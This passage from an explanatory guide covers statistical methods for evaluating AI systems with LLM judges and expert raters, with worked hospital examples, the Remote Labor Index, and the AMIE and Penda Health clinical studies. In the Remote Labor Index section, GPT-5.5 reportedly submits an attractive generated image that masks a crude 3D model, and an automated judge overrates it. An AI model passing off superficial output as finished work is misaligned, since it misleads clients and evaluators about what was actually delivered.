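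The hospital's judge gives only two scores, so there are two bands. With 200 labels, the hospital would draw 157 from the passes and 43 from the fails. This prevents the sample from containing too many passes or fails by chance, an imbalance that tuned PPI corrects afterwards. The standard error is 2.6 points with either method, but only tuned PPI requires the hospital to estimate a weight.

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested how much a team can gain beyond this. They used three sets of human preferences between chatbot replies and one set of human judgments on whether the cited source supported each answer from 19 question-answering systems. Since these verdicts already existed, the researchers could hide them, reveal only those each method selected, and compare the method's estimate with the result from all the verdicts. In the main tests,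 each method could use a quarter of the verdicts.

Sampling from ten score bands reduced error considerably. On the preference data, sampling without the bands gave a mean squared error 7% to 62% higher, and for some question-answering systems it was more than twice as high. The benefit disappeared when the researchers shuffled the scores among the outputs, so it came from the information in the scores. Adding the best possible fixed linear correction to the bands reduced the mean squared error by only another 1.0% to 5.3%, so a team that stratifies finely has little reason to apply PPI as well.

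Ten bands can be too many when there are few labels. One dataset had four groups of tasks, so ten bands per group made 40 strata. With a budget of 100 labels, 30 of those strata got only two labels each, and five bands per group gave a lower error.

How labels are divided among strata also matters. Choi and colleagues stratified GPT-5.5's answers on MMLU-Pro by the confidence the model reported in each answer, then simulated audits with 200 labels. Giving every stratum the same number of labels led to a typical error of 4.6 percentage points, compared with 2.5 when labels were allocated in proportion to stratum size. A simple random sample would have had an error of about 2.8, so the equal split was worse than not stratifying. Most answers fell into a few large strata, and the equal split put too many labels in the small ones. The reported confidence only had to separate answers that were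 more often right from those that were less often right; it did not have to be an accurate probability.

### Labelling where the judge is unsure

A team learns little from expert labels on outputs that the judge almost always gets right, so it might use active sampling, which means labelling more of the outputs that the judge is likelier to get wrong. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the best probability of labelling an output is proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on it. Experts label every output above a certain level of uncertainty.

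Suppose the hospital's judge could divide the drafts into a sure half, where it is wrong 5% of the time, and an unsure half, where it is wrong 26% of the time, so that its average error rate is still 15.5%. The best policy would be to label about 3% of the sure half and 7% of the unsure half. For the same precision, this would cost 13% less than labelling 5.3% of all drafts with ordinary PPI. The saving is modest, even though the judge is five times as likely to be wrong on the unsure half, because the best labelling rate rises only with the square root of the error rate, which keeps the two rates fairly close.

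In the researchers' test on Chatbot Arena data, active sampling needed about 40% of the usual budget to estimate how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 with a typical error of 5 points. In place of human labels, the test used a majority vote of ten runs of Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheaper judge was a small Gemma model trained to predict Gemini's choices. A judge trained to imitate one rater is likely to agree with it more closely than an ordinary judge agrees with clinicians.

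Most of that saving also came from combining the two raters. Actively choosing which outputs to label added little over labelling at the best fixed rate. The method's settings came from comparisons between other models, and the budget did not include the labels for those comparisons. Reaching an error of 5 points requires at most 100 labels without a judge, so the method saved at most about 60. When the researchers instead found the settings by labelling all of the first 200 outputs, the gains were smaller but still consistent, including in a test with human labels for whether answers were correct and supported by their sources.

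Active sampling depends on the judge's scores showing where it is likely to be wrong. Liu and colleagues used them to decide how many labels each score band should get. Mean squared error fell for 13 of the 19 question-answering systems, and the changes ranged from a 50% reduction to a 72% increase. In the worst case, the judge gave near-certain scores to the answers in the highest band, but people accepted only 77% of them. The method cut that band's labels from 25 to five, leaving too few to measure how often the judge was wrong there.

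The choice of baseline can make active sampling look better than it is. One published active method beat random sampling within its own procedure for 18 of the 19 systems. It beat simple proportional sampling from ten bands for only four systems, and another active method did so for seven. The first method also exceeded its label budget in about half of the runs, because it controlled only the average number of labels.

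A team can instead spend part of its budget on a pilot to learn where experts' verdicts vary most. Liu and colleagues found that averaging the pilot's recommended allocation with one based only on judge scores gave a lower mean squared error than the score-based allocation alone for 17 of the 19 systems. However, the usual 95% intervals then contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time, because the pilot's results affected the weights given to its own labels. For a final claim, a reliable interval matters more than a slightly smaller error. Proportional sampling within score bands is therefore the best default, and a team should adopt an active method only if that method has outperformed the default on similar past data.

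### Letting an unsure judge escalate

The methods so far estimate an average. Sometimes a team instead needs a reliable verdict on each output, for example to decide which drafts a clinician must read before the hospital sends them. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2025) addresses this with selective judging, in which the judge gives a verdict only when its confidence is high enough and passes other cases to a more reliable rater. The team chooses how often the judge should agree with people, then uses labelled examples to find the confidence threshold that achieves this.

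The guarantee covers the rate of agreement on the cases the judge keeps, not the average score, and it assumes that new cases resemble the labelled examples. If a judge agrees with clinicians on 95% of the drafts it keeps, its pass rate on those drafts can still be up to 5 points too high or too low, with the largest error when all its mistakes go in one direction.

Escalation is also an expensive way to measure quality. If the judge graded the half of the hospital's 5,000 drafts it was sure about and clinicians read the other 2,500, the clinicians' labels would cost $50,000. A sample that estimates the pass rate with the precision of 200 labels would cost about $3,000. Leaving the unsure cases out of the average would be cheap but misleading. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* points out that a judge's abstentions can depend on how well the system performs. If 85% of the sure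 half and 55% of the unsure half were acceptable, the hospital would report a pass rate of 85% when the true rate was 70%.

High agreement on the kept cases can also hide the most important failures. If 95% of the 2,500 kept drafts were acceptable, a judge that passed them all would meet a 95% guarantee, but 125 unacceptable replies would go to patients without clinician review.

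## The expert study behind a final claim

The final claim depends on the expert labels, no matter how a team combines its judge with its experts. The study that produces those labels needs more care than everyday testing, and the team makes most of the important decisions before any expert reads an output.

### From a claim to a study design

Suppose the hospital has improved its assistant and expects clinicians to approve about 90% of its drafts. It starts by writing down the claim it wants to show: clinicians who answer patients' messages at this hospital would approve more than 85% of the drafts version 3.2 writes for adult outpatients. This specifies the raters, the threshold, the system and the messages. With a vaguer claim, such as "the assistant is accurate", the team could choose all four after seeing the results.

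The team then freezes the system, including the prompt, the dated model version, the search settings and the code. If developers fix a fault halfway through the study, the results will cover two versions of the system, and patients will never use the first.

The test messages should be a random sample of those that arrive after the freeze, so that nobody could have tuned the assistant on them. They should also match the intended use. For EuroExec, the benchmark of European business decisions, Arnal and colleagues had experts rewrite each question until Claude Haiku 4.5 met no more than 60% of the question's checklist, which took about 30 attempts on average. The best model they tested, Fable 5, solved 56.9% of the resulting questions. Difficult questions help separate strong models, but this figure doesn't measure the share of ordinary executive questions that Fable 5 can handle.

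A score is hard to interpret without a comparator. An approval rate of 90% is impressive if clinicians approve 88% of their colleagues' replies, but disappointing if they approve 99%. The hospital can measure that rate by mixing clinicians' replies to the same messages in with the drafts. Arnal and colleagues did this for 33 questions, and the human answers met the study's standard for a solved question 92.4% of the time. However, the people who wrote those answers had also written the questions and the checklists, so they knew which points would earn credit. An expert who had not seen the checklist would have been a fairer comparator.

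Raters should not know who wrote each reply. The Rwandan clinicians' preference for answers by other clinicians shows why. Style can reveal the author even without a name. The hospital can remove signatures, standardise the formatting, shuffle the replies, and ask raters afterwards to guess which ones the assistant wrote. If they guess correctly far more often than chance, the blinding has failed.

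The team also has to decide who counts as an expert before recruiting any. For the hospital, this could be a registered clinician who has answered patients' messages for at least a year and did not help to build the assistant. The clinicians practise on drafts from outside the study and discuss their disagreements. The team clarifies the rubric (the written rating criteria), which then stays fixed. A second clinician independently rates at least 100 of the study's drafts, chosen at random, to show how much the result depends on who did the rating. Rating 100 drafts costs $2,000.

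Finally, before collecting any ratings, the team writes an analysis plan that covers what counts as acceptable, how to settle disagreements, how to handle missing ratings, and which subgroups to report. Without this plan, a team that falls just short of 85% could decide to count drafts needing "minor edits" as acceptable. *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP* (2024) recommends registering such plans in advance, along with more piloting and testing.

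### Why tuning labels are not evidence

Developers cannot measure how good the assistant is with the same labels they used to improve it. Suppose clinicians rejected 60 of 200 drafts during development, and the developers revised the prompt until the assistant handled 40 of those 60 messages properly. The assistant now passes on 180 of the 200 messages, or 90%. If 20 of those 40 fixes rely on instructions written for specific messages, the pass rate on new messages would be only 80%.

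Reusing the labels that tuned the judge can bias the final estimate in a less obvious way. The hospital's original judge overrated the assistant by 8.5 points. Suppose developers revised its prompt until it overrated the 200 tuning drafts by only 3 points, but it still overrated new drafts by 8.5. If the hospital used the tuning labels for ordinary PPI, it would subtract 3 points from the judge's 78.5% and report 75.5%, although the true rate would still be 70%.

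The labels in the final study can be used both to correct for the judge's errors and to support the claim, because neither the judge nor the assistant has changed in response to them. As with any held-out set, this no longer holds once developers use the labels to improve either one. Repeating the study until it succeeds is also misleading. If the true rate is exactly 85%, a single study has about a 2.5% chance of producing a 95% interval entirely above 85%. With five studies, the chance of getting at least one such interval rises to about 12%.

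### How many outputs to rate

To estimate one rate from a random sample, the number of outputs needed is:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / margin²

Here p is the expected rate. For a rate of 90% and a margin of 3 points, n is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0009, or about 384, which would cost the hospital $7,680. If the hospital expected a rate of 70%, it would need about 900. Combining the labels with the original judge's verdicts through tuned PPI would reduce the 384 to about 280.

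A study with a margin of 3 points can still fail to support a true claim. If the true rate is 90%, a study of 384 drafts has about an 82% chance of showing that the rate is above 85%. If the true rate is 87%, the claim is still true, but the chance falls to 18%. This chance of detecting a real difference is the study's power.

Comparing two systems takes more outputs, because both rates are uncertain. For 80% power, the number in each group is:

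n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

Detecting a difference between pass rates of 80% and 85% takes about 900 outputs per system, or $36,000 of clinician time. If both systems answer the same messages, the number needed depends on how often only one of them passes. Suppose only the better system passes on 10% of messages and only the other passes on 5%. Then about 470 messages are enough, and rating both replies to each costs $18,800.

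Graded scores can further reduce the number of questions needed. Arnal and colleagues repeatedly drew smaller samples from their 413 questions and tested each model's average score against that of the next model in the ranking. With 100 questions, the median p-value was below 0.01 for every pair. For the closest pair, up to half of studies that size would still get a p-value above 0.01, and up to about a quarter would get one above the usual 0.05 threshold.

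### Rare failures

Averages reveal little about failures that are rare but serious, such as advising a patient with a heart attack to wait until Monday. If clinicians find no such failure in n drafts, the highest rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If raters find no failures in 300 drafts, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1%, because a system that failed once in every 100 drafts would still get through 300 without a failure 5% of the time. At 100,000 messages a year, a 1% rate could mean 1,000 serious failures. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 drafts without a failure and costs $60,000. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 costs $600,000. If raters notice only 80% of failures, the limit for 300 drafts rises to 1.25%.

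The hospital can learn more by sampling from the riskiest messages. Suppose 5% of messages mention symptoms that could be an emergency. If clinicians find no serious failure in 300 drafts from this group, the failure rate within it is at most about 1%, or 0.05% of all messages. This sample doesn't measure failures in the other 95%, which need a sample of their own.

### When 300 ratings are worth fewer

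The formulas above assume independent ratings. Two clinicians who rate the same draft are partly reporting the same fact, and one clinician who rates a hundred drafts applies the same personal standard to all of them. For groups of k related ratings, a standard approximation is:

equivalent independent ratings = total ratings / [1 + (k − 1) × correlation within a group]

The table applies this to 300 ratings, assuming a correlation of 0.6 between clinicians' verdicts on the same draft and 0.02 between one clinician's verdicts on different drafts. At a pass rate of 70%, even the correlation of 0.02 implies that clinicians' personal pass rates have a standard deviation of 6.5 points.

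| How the hospital obtains 300 ratings | Equivalent independent ratings |
|---|---|
| 300 drafts, each rated by a different clinician | 300 |
| 300 drafts, 30 clinicians rating 10 each | 254 |
| 100 drafts, three ratings each, all by different clinicians | 136 |
| 300 drafts, 3 clinicians rating 100 each | 101 |
| 300 drafts, 1 clinician rating all of them | 43 |

For a precise average, rating new drafts helps more than getting second ratings of old ones, and ten clinicians are better than two. Having few clinicians reduces precision when the claim is about clinicians in general. A claim about what one named clinician would approve doesn't have this problem, but few readers would find it useful. Several messages from one patient, or several drafts for one message, are also related. A bootstrap can account for this by resampling whole patients and whole clinicians instead of single ratings.

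### What published studies leave out

Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) examined how well researchers document such studies in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*. They started with 9,172 papers from the main computational linguistics conferences of 2023 to 2025. To find papers that generate long-form text and use people to evaluate it, they used a keyword search and a majority vote of three language models, which left 1,891. They sampled 356 of these, from 2024 and 2025, and confirmed that 284 met both conditions.

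Five people then read the 284 papers and recorded which of 20 details about its human evaluation each one reported. They counted a detail as reported if the paper gave any information about it. The table shows some of the results.

| Detail | Papers that omit it |
|---|---|
| Number of outputs rated | 15% |
| Number of raters | 23% |
| Guidelines for raters | 48% |
| Agreement between raters | 54% |
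| Method for resolving disagreements | 70% |
| Steps to ensure good ratings | 78% |
| Limitations of the human evaluation | 82% |
| Rules for including or excluding raters | 86% |
| Any standard error, standard deviation or confidence interval | 90% |
| Power analysis to choose the sample size | 100% |

The median paper reported seven of the 20 details, and only five papers reported more than 13. Some omissions are reasonable, since a study with one rater has no agreement to report, but Mei and colleagues expected most studies to report 15 or 16.

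Among papers that gave numbers, the median was 170 outputs and three raters. A sample of 170 estimates a 70% pass rate to within 7 points. A study that compares two systems using 170 outputs from each has an 80% chance of detecting a difference about as large as that between pass rates of 80% and 91%, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Many published comparisons are therefore probably too small to detect the improvements researchers hope to find.

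Human evaluation is also becoming less common in this field. The language models classified 66% of the long-form papers at the 2023 ACL conference as using it, compared with 44% in 2025. Researchers increasingly use human ratings to check LLM judges, but Mei and colleagues saw no obvious improvement in how those papers documented the ratings.

These figures measure what papers reported, so some researchers may have taken precautions they did not describe. The coding was also imperfect. On yes-or-no questions about five papers, the three junior coders agreed with the lead researchers 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51. The paper's sample paragraph, included to show how briefly a study can report such details, gives different figures for the same check (73% and 0.54). Coding errors of this size cannot explain the largest gaps in the table.

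### Whether human evaluations replicate

The best recent evidence comes from a project in which laboratories repeat published human evaluations with new raters. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) reports eight repeats of six experiments. The last column shows how many pairs of systems were ranked in the same order as in the original experiment.

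| What raters judged | Raters in each repeat | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Informativeness of summaries | 7 | 6 of 6 |
| Meaning preserved in paraphrases (two repeats) | 120 | 6 of 6 in both |
| Readability of questions and answers | 5 | 3 of 3 |
| Overall quality of summaries (two repeats) | 4 | 1 of 1, then 0 of 1 |
| Meaning preserved after a change of style | 6 | 6 of 15 |
| Factual errors in scientific definitions | 2 | 1 of 3 |

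The full order of systems stayed the same in five of the eight repeats. One of those five compared only two systems, which would keep the same order half the time by chance. Mille and Lorandi (2025), who ran that repeat, still considered the original study poorly reproducible because the scores varied widely and their raters seldom agreed.

Absolute scores were less stable than rankings. In the readability experiment, one system's average fell from 4.71 to 3.85 out of 5 even though the order was unchanged. In the experiment on factual errors, the original pair of raters agreed that 16%, 33% and 67% of three systems' definitions contained errors, while the new pair put the figures at 57%, 51% and 54%. That task is the closest of the six to checking medical replies, so a hospital that had published an error rate based on two raters would have had good reason to doubt it.

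Across the project's studies since 2023, scores usually varied less when there were more raters and when raters had only two or three options. These patterns are only suggestive, because nobody assigned the number of raters or the scale at random, and the harder tasks often had fewer raters. The original researchers had also supplied detailed instructions for the repeats, and most of the papers that Mei and colleagues read would be harder to repeat from the published description.

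In *Evolving Stances on Reproducibility*, Thomson, Reiter and colleagues (2025) attribute such differences to new samples of outputs or raters as well as to poor practice. So even in a well-run study, a confidence interval that accounts only for the sample of outputs is too narrow.

### The Remote Labor Index

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that uses human graders for its headline score, even though they are slow and expensive. It contains 240 freelance projects in areas such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Each includes a client's brief, input files and the work a professional delivered. The professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project. An AI agent attempts the same project, and three graders decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. The automation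 rate is the share of projects on which the agent succeeds.

The graders studied videos and written instructions, which the researchers revised until agreement on a sample reached at least 85%. Graders also learned not to penalize an agent for minor flaws that also appeared in the professional's work. A verdict took 11.4 minutes on average, so three verdicts on each of the 240 projects take about 137 hours per agent.

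Graders using the final instructions agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence of reliability because nearly all the work failed. Two graders who each passed 3% of projects at random would agree 94.2% of the time. The researchers' own checks are more informative. They reviewed every success and regraded one agent's work on each of 50 random projects, and found none that graders had wrongly rejected. By the formula for rare failures, up to 5.8% of projects could still have been wrongly rejected. The best agent's automation rate at the time was 2.5%, so its true rate could have been about 8%. The graders also knew which work came from an AI, which could have made them stricter.

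The best score has since risen quickly. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported scores of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. All three scored higher than every model evaluated before them.

With 240 projects, the 95% interval around Fable 5's score runs from about 12% to 21%, well above the 2.5% recorded in 2025. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 differ by only five projects, which could be due to chance. The first figure published for Fable 5 was 16.1%, after US export controls had interrupted the evaluation at 218 projects, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report. The organisers also reported that the score would be 14.6% if all 22 missing projects were counted as failures. Reporting a worst-case figure like this is a good way to handle missing ratings, and a team can commit to it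 in advance.

The Center for AI Safety also built an automated judge that opens the files in professional software. It set the judge's pass threshold so that the results matched the human rate of 3.3% on four earlier agents, then applied the judge to two newer models.

| Model | Human graders | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier agents, used to set the threshold | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
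| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge ranked the models almost as people did but overstated the new models' success by a factor of two to three. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude. A grader has to open the 3D file to notice this, and the Center found that judges struggle to operate the software needed to do so. The labels used to calibrate the judge came from older systems, so they reflected the kinds of failure those systems produced.

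The automation rate applies only to work like the projects in the set. Mazeika and colleagues left out jobs that require contact with clients or teamwork, which probably makes the rate higher than it would be for all remote work. They also left out categories where AI could already do many projects, such as content writing, and this makes the rate lower. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that even a high score would not mean that AI could take over whole professions, because the projects are well defined and largely self-contained.

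### Are experts too inconsistent to be the standard?

Treating experts' verdicts as the truth may seem arbitrary when the experts contradict one another. In EuroExec, two experts' overall scores for the same answer had a correlation of only 0.29, and the LLM judge matched individual experts better than they matched each other. Other researchers can also rerun the judge to reproduce a result based on its verdicts.

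*Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), a study of how AI companions describe themselves, partly accepts this argument. Two people given the same instructions could not agree on whether a new self-description added anything to earlier ones, so the researchers kept an LLM judge's labels as their main measure and used the human labels to test how much the result depended on whose labels were used.

One reply is that a study does not need a reliable verdict on every output. If experts' errors are independent, the reliability of the average of k ratings is:

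reliability of the average = k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

When the correlation between two experts' general scores is 0.29, averaging the scores of two raters gives a reliability of 0.45, five raters 0.67 and ten raters 0.80. Averaging over many outputs also helps, which is why Arnal and colleagues could rank six models with great confidence despite the weak correlation. Clearer criteria can improve reliability as much as adding raters. The correlation between two experts using checklists was 0.52, so one expert with a checklist was more reliable than two giving general scores.

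Having several clinicians rate each draft also reduces the bias caused by individual rating mistakes, which a larger sample of drafts would not. Suppose each clinician wrongly rejects 5% of good drafts and wrongly approves 20% of bad ones. If 90% of an assistant's drafts are good, single ratings would approve 87.5% on average. A majority vote of three clinicians would approve 90.4% if their mistakes are independent. Mistakes that clinicians share, such as following outdated guidance, would remain.

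Adjudication works best when one expert has missed something. Two clinicians rate a draft separately, and if they disagree, a third reads both explanations without knowing who wrote them. If clinicians disagree on 15% of 384 drafts, the third ratings add about $1,200 to the $15,360 for the first two. But when both verdicts are reasonable, adjudication only replaces a real difference of opinion with the third clinician's preference. The team should keep the original ratings so that readers can see how often this might have happened.

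Reporting the result under each set of ratings shows how much the disagreement matters. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, the main figure was about a quarter by the judge's labels, about a third by the two coders' consensus, and between half and three-fifths by either coder's labels alone. Even if the judge's figure was reproducible, a reader who saw only that figure would not know that using one coder's labels could more than double it. The hospital could likewise report the approval rate for each clinician, or for the strictest and most lenient groups, next to the overall figure.

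A judge can also be consistent but inaccurate, as the Rwandan study showed, and a claim that clinicians would approve a draft is about clinicians' opinions. The objection is much stronger when a criterion is so vague that trained clinicians agree barely more often than chance. Adding raters would then only produce a precise average of unrelated opinions, so the hospital should make a narrower claim, such as how often the drafts contradict the patient's record.

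## From expert ratings to results in use

A clinician who approves a draft reply is predicting that it will serve the patient well. The approval does not measure whether the patient reads the reply, understands it or recovers sooner. It is what medical researchers call a surrogate outcome, a measure that stands in for a result that would take longer or cost more to observe.

A surrogate measure can improve while the result gets worse. Suppose clinicians approve 90% of the assistant's drafts, patients understand 80% of the approved replies, and they follow the advice in 75% of the replies they understand. Patients then follow sound advice after 54% of messages. If a new version writes longer replies, clinicians might approve 95% of them but patients might understand only 70% of the approved ones. The share would then fall to about 50%, even though an expert study would favour the new version.

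Raters in a study have time to read carefully, but clinicians who use the drafts may not. If 10% of drafts are unacceptable and clinicians miss 40% of those, 4% of patients get an unacceptable reply.

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, encountered this gap with an early version of AI Consult, an LLM tool that comments on a clinician's notes during a visit. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes an audit in which Penda's quality team scored 100 random outputs from 1 to 5. The team gave 85 of them a 4 or 5 and found none unsafe. But clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

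Field tests, randomised trials and monitoring measure results in use, which expert ratings leave out. In a field test, people use the system for its intended purpose while the team records what happens. In a randomised trial, the team randomly assigns who gets the system, so if the groups' results differ by more than chance would explain, the system is probably the cause. Monitoring tracks the system after release, when its users and components may change.

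### AMIE, from simulated patients to real ones

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) interviews patients by text chat and suggests possible diagnoses. Researchers have tested it at three stages.

| Stage | Cases | Raters | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated consultations | 11,686 dialogues per training round | LLM judges | Automatic feedback improved the conversations |
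| Blinded study with actors | 159 scenarios | 33 specialists, three per case, and 20 actors | AMIE beat physicians on 30 of 32 specialist criteria and 25 of 26 actor criteria |
| Clinic study | 100 patients, 98 in the analysis | Eight physicians, three per case, and the patients | AMIE listed the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and no supervisor stopped a chat |

Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, trained the first version of AMIE partly on conversations between copies of the model. One copy played a patient from a written case, another played the doctor, and a third, which had the diagnosis, gave the doctor feedback on how to improve. In an earlier version of the paper, *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI*, Tu, Palepu and colleagues (2024) report that they used AMIE itself to judge the quality of conversations and another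 Google model to compare diagnoses with the known answers.

This stage let the researchers test far more conversations than specialists could have read. In one simulated test, AMIE handled many patient personalities but was less accurate with patients who had low English literacy. Simulation can reveal such weaknesses early, but the researchers acknowledge that their simulated patients did not cover the full range of real backgrounds and motivations.

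The second stage added a comparison with 20 primary care physicians. Actors played each scenario twice by text chat, once with AMIE and once with a physician, in random order and without knowing which was which. The specialists found AMIE's lists of possible diagnoses more accurate at every length from one to ten. The automatic rater also scored AMIE higher, but for lists of fewer than four the difference could have been due to chance. This would be expected if the rater's errors made real differences look smaller.

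When AMIE diagnosed patients from the physicians' interviews instead of its own, the automatic rater found no significant difference in accuracy. Tu and colleagues inferred that AMIE gathered information about as well as the physicians and interpreted it better. But this result is weak evidence that there was no difference, because the same rater had failed to confirm a gap that specialists found.

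The physicians were also not used to diagnosing by text chat. Only ten scenarios focused on patients with no worrying new diagnosis, although ruling out disease is most of the work in primary care.

The third stage took place at a Boston clinic between April and November 2025. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A physician watched every chat and could stop it if harm seemed likely. The patient's own clinician then received the transcript.

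No supervisor stopped a chat, though one corrected AMIE for describing a past operation as upcoming. With no stops in 100 chats, the true rate of stops could be as high as 3%. The clinic also excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and people seeking mental health care.

Use with real patients revealed problems that tests with actors could not. Of the 114 people who began, 14 did not complete the study's chat, mostly because of technical problems or protocol deviations. In 16 of 60 surveys, clinicians said they had had no chance to read the transcript or summary before the appointment. Fewer than half of the patients thought AMIE would keep their information confidential.

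Patients also tended to give lower ratings than actors had in earlier studies. Physicians rated the conversations higher than patients did on all four questions that both groups answered, including one about empathy. Ratings from actors and physicians therefore did not reliably reflect patients' experience, although the actors and patients used different versions of AMIE.

The 90% figure for diagnoses has a 95% interval of about 82% to 94%. Three physicians established the final diagnoses from patients' records eight weeks after the appointments, but the treating clinicians had received AMIE's suggestions, so the records were not independent of it. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed the diagnosis. AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher in these cases, possibly because clinicians sometimes adopted its suggestions. But the difference was not significant, and these complaints may have been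 easier to diagnose.

Physicians who compared AMIE's plans with the clinicians' found similar overall quality but judged the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective. The blinding was imperfect. Brodeur and colleagues report that raters correctly guessed which plan was AMIE's in 59% of cases. Raters made a guess in only 84% of cases, so about 70% of their guesses were right, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

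The study shows that AMIE could work in a supervised clinic. It had no comparison group of patients who did not use AMIE, so it cannot show whether AMIE improved anyone's care.

Google has used the same sequence for later versions. For a version that manages illness over several visits, *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (2026) describes choosing between designs using automatic ratings on 20 scenarios. The human comparison then involved 21 physicians and 100 scenarios, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management*. For video consultations, *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026) replaced the specialist raters with 20 primary care physicians, who are closer peers of the doctors in the study.

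### Fewer errors in Kenya, but similar outcomes

Penda redesigned AI Consult to run in the background and show a green, yellow or red signal at each stage of a visit. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who can still overrule it. From January to April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians in 15 clinics. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits.

A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult. Two OpenAI models also rated visits. The table shows how much lower the error rate was among clinicians with the tool in the main study period.

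| Kind of error | Physicians' ratings | GPT-4.1's ratings | o3's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 31.8% | 46.5% | 46.4% |
| Investigations | 10.3% | 9.9% | 13.7% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 19.4% | 16.4% |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 21.5% | 19.1% |

Korom and colleagues suggest that the models may have overstated the benefit because AI Consult is itself an LLM that assesses notes. Clinicians may have learned to write notes that suit an LLM. But the physicians may have understated the benefit. Two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error, with kappas of 0.22 to 0.29, and human rating mistakes make real differences look smaller, just as an LLM judge's do.

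All the raters saw only the written notes. By the end of the study, the median note was 600 characters long for clinicians with the tool and 490 for the others. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect fuller notes rather than better care, especially in history-taking, where a missing detail counts as an error. The ratings also do not capture the longer visits, which lasted a median of 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it.

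The benefit depended heavily on whether clinicians acted on the alerts. In the first month, treatment errors were only 4.3% lower with the tool, a difference that could be due to chance. Many clinicians left red alerts unresolved, and some alerts arrived too slowly to be useful. Penda made the software faster, coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with colleagues. The share of visits that ended with a red alert then fell from 35–40% to 20% among clinicians with the tool, but stayed near 40% among the others.

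Patients in the two groups reported similar outcomes. Eight days after a visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. Only about 38% of patients answered, roughly 7,900 in the AI group and 7,300 in the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this small, the study would have needed about 24,000 answers per group.

Patients' later behavior can also be misleading. Those who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because some were satisfied with getting the medicine they wanted.

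A second test, from April to July 2025, used a stricter measure of patients' outcomes. Agweyu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinicians at 16 facilities and enrolled 9,691 patients. Experts decided which patients had experienced treatment failure within 14 days. The medical news site ReachMD reports that the rate was 2.2% with the tool and 2.0% without it, and that the difference was not significant. But clinicians with the tool made better decisions and wrote better notes, and antibiotic-related costs were lower.

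This result does not rule out that better decisions help patients. If the patients split evenly between the groups, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.4 percentage points fewer failures to 0.8 more, and allowing for differences between clinicians would widen it. If the tool cut failures by 13%, about as much as it cut physician-rated treatment errors in the first study, the rate would fall from 2.0% to 1.74%. A trial would need about 43,000 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, detecting modest gains in such a setting would take more than 100,000 patients.

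But the trial limits what anyone can infer from the ratings. The first study's figures imply that physicians found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without AI Consult, while only about 4% of the patients who answered felt no better after eight days. Most of these errors evidently do not delay recovery in the short term, though some may cause harm later or to other people, as unnecessary antibiotics can.

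The hospital would face similar difficulties. Suppose it measured how many patients write again within a week about the same problem. Detecting a fall from 10% to 8% with 80% power would take about 3,200 patients per group. Randomising clinicians would be safer than randomising patients, because a clinician may learn from the assistant and write better replies even without it. Penda saw such learning: among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35%. However, randomising clinicians would require more patients, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. With 100 patients per clinician and a correlation of 0.02 between their results, the trial would need about 9,600 patients per group.

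### Model testing, red teaming and field testing

Few teams can run a trial that large for every release. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is developing a smaller-scale approach in its ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI). NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) sets out three levels of testing:

- Model testing checks whether an application has the capabilities its developer claims. The hospital could run its assistant on stored messages with known requirements.
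- Red teaming looks for ways to cause harm and puts the safeguards under stress. Staff could try to make the assistant recommend a dangerous dose.
- Field testing examines regular use by people in what NIST calls "pseudo-real world conditions". Volunteers could bring their own questions to the assistant for a week.

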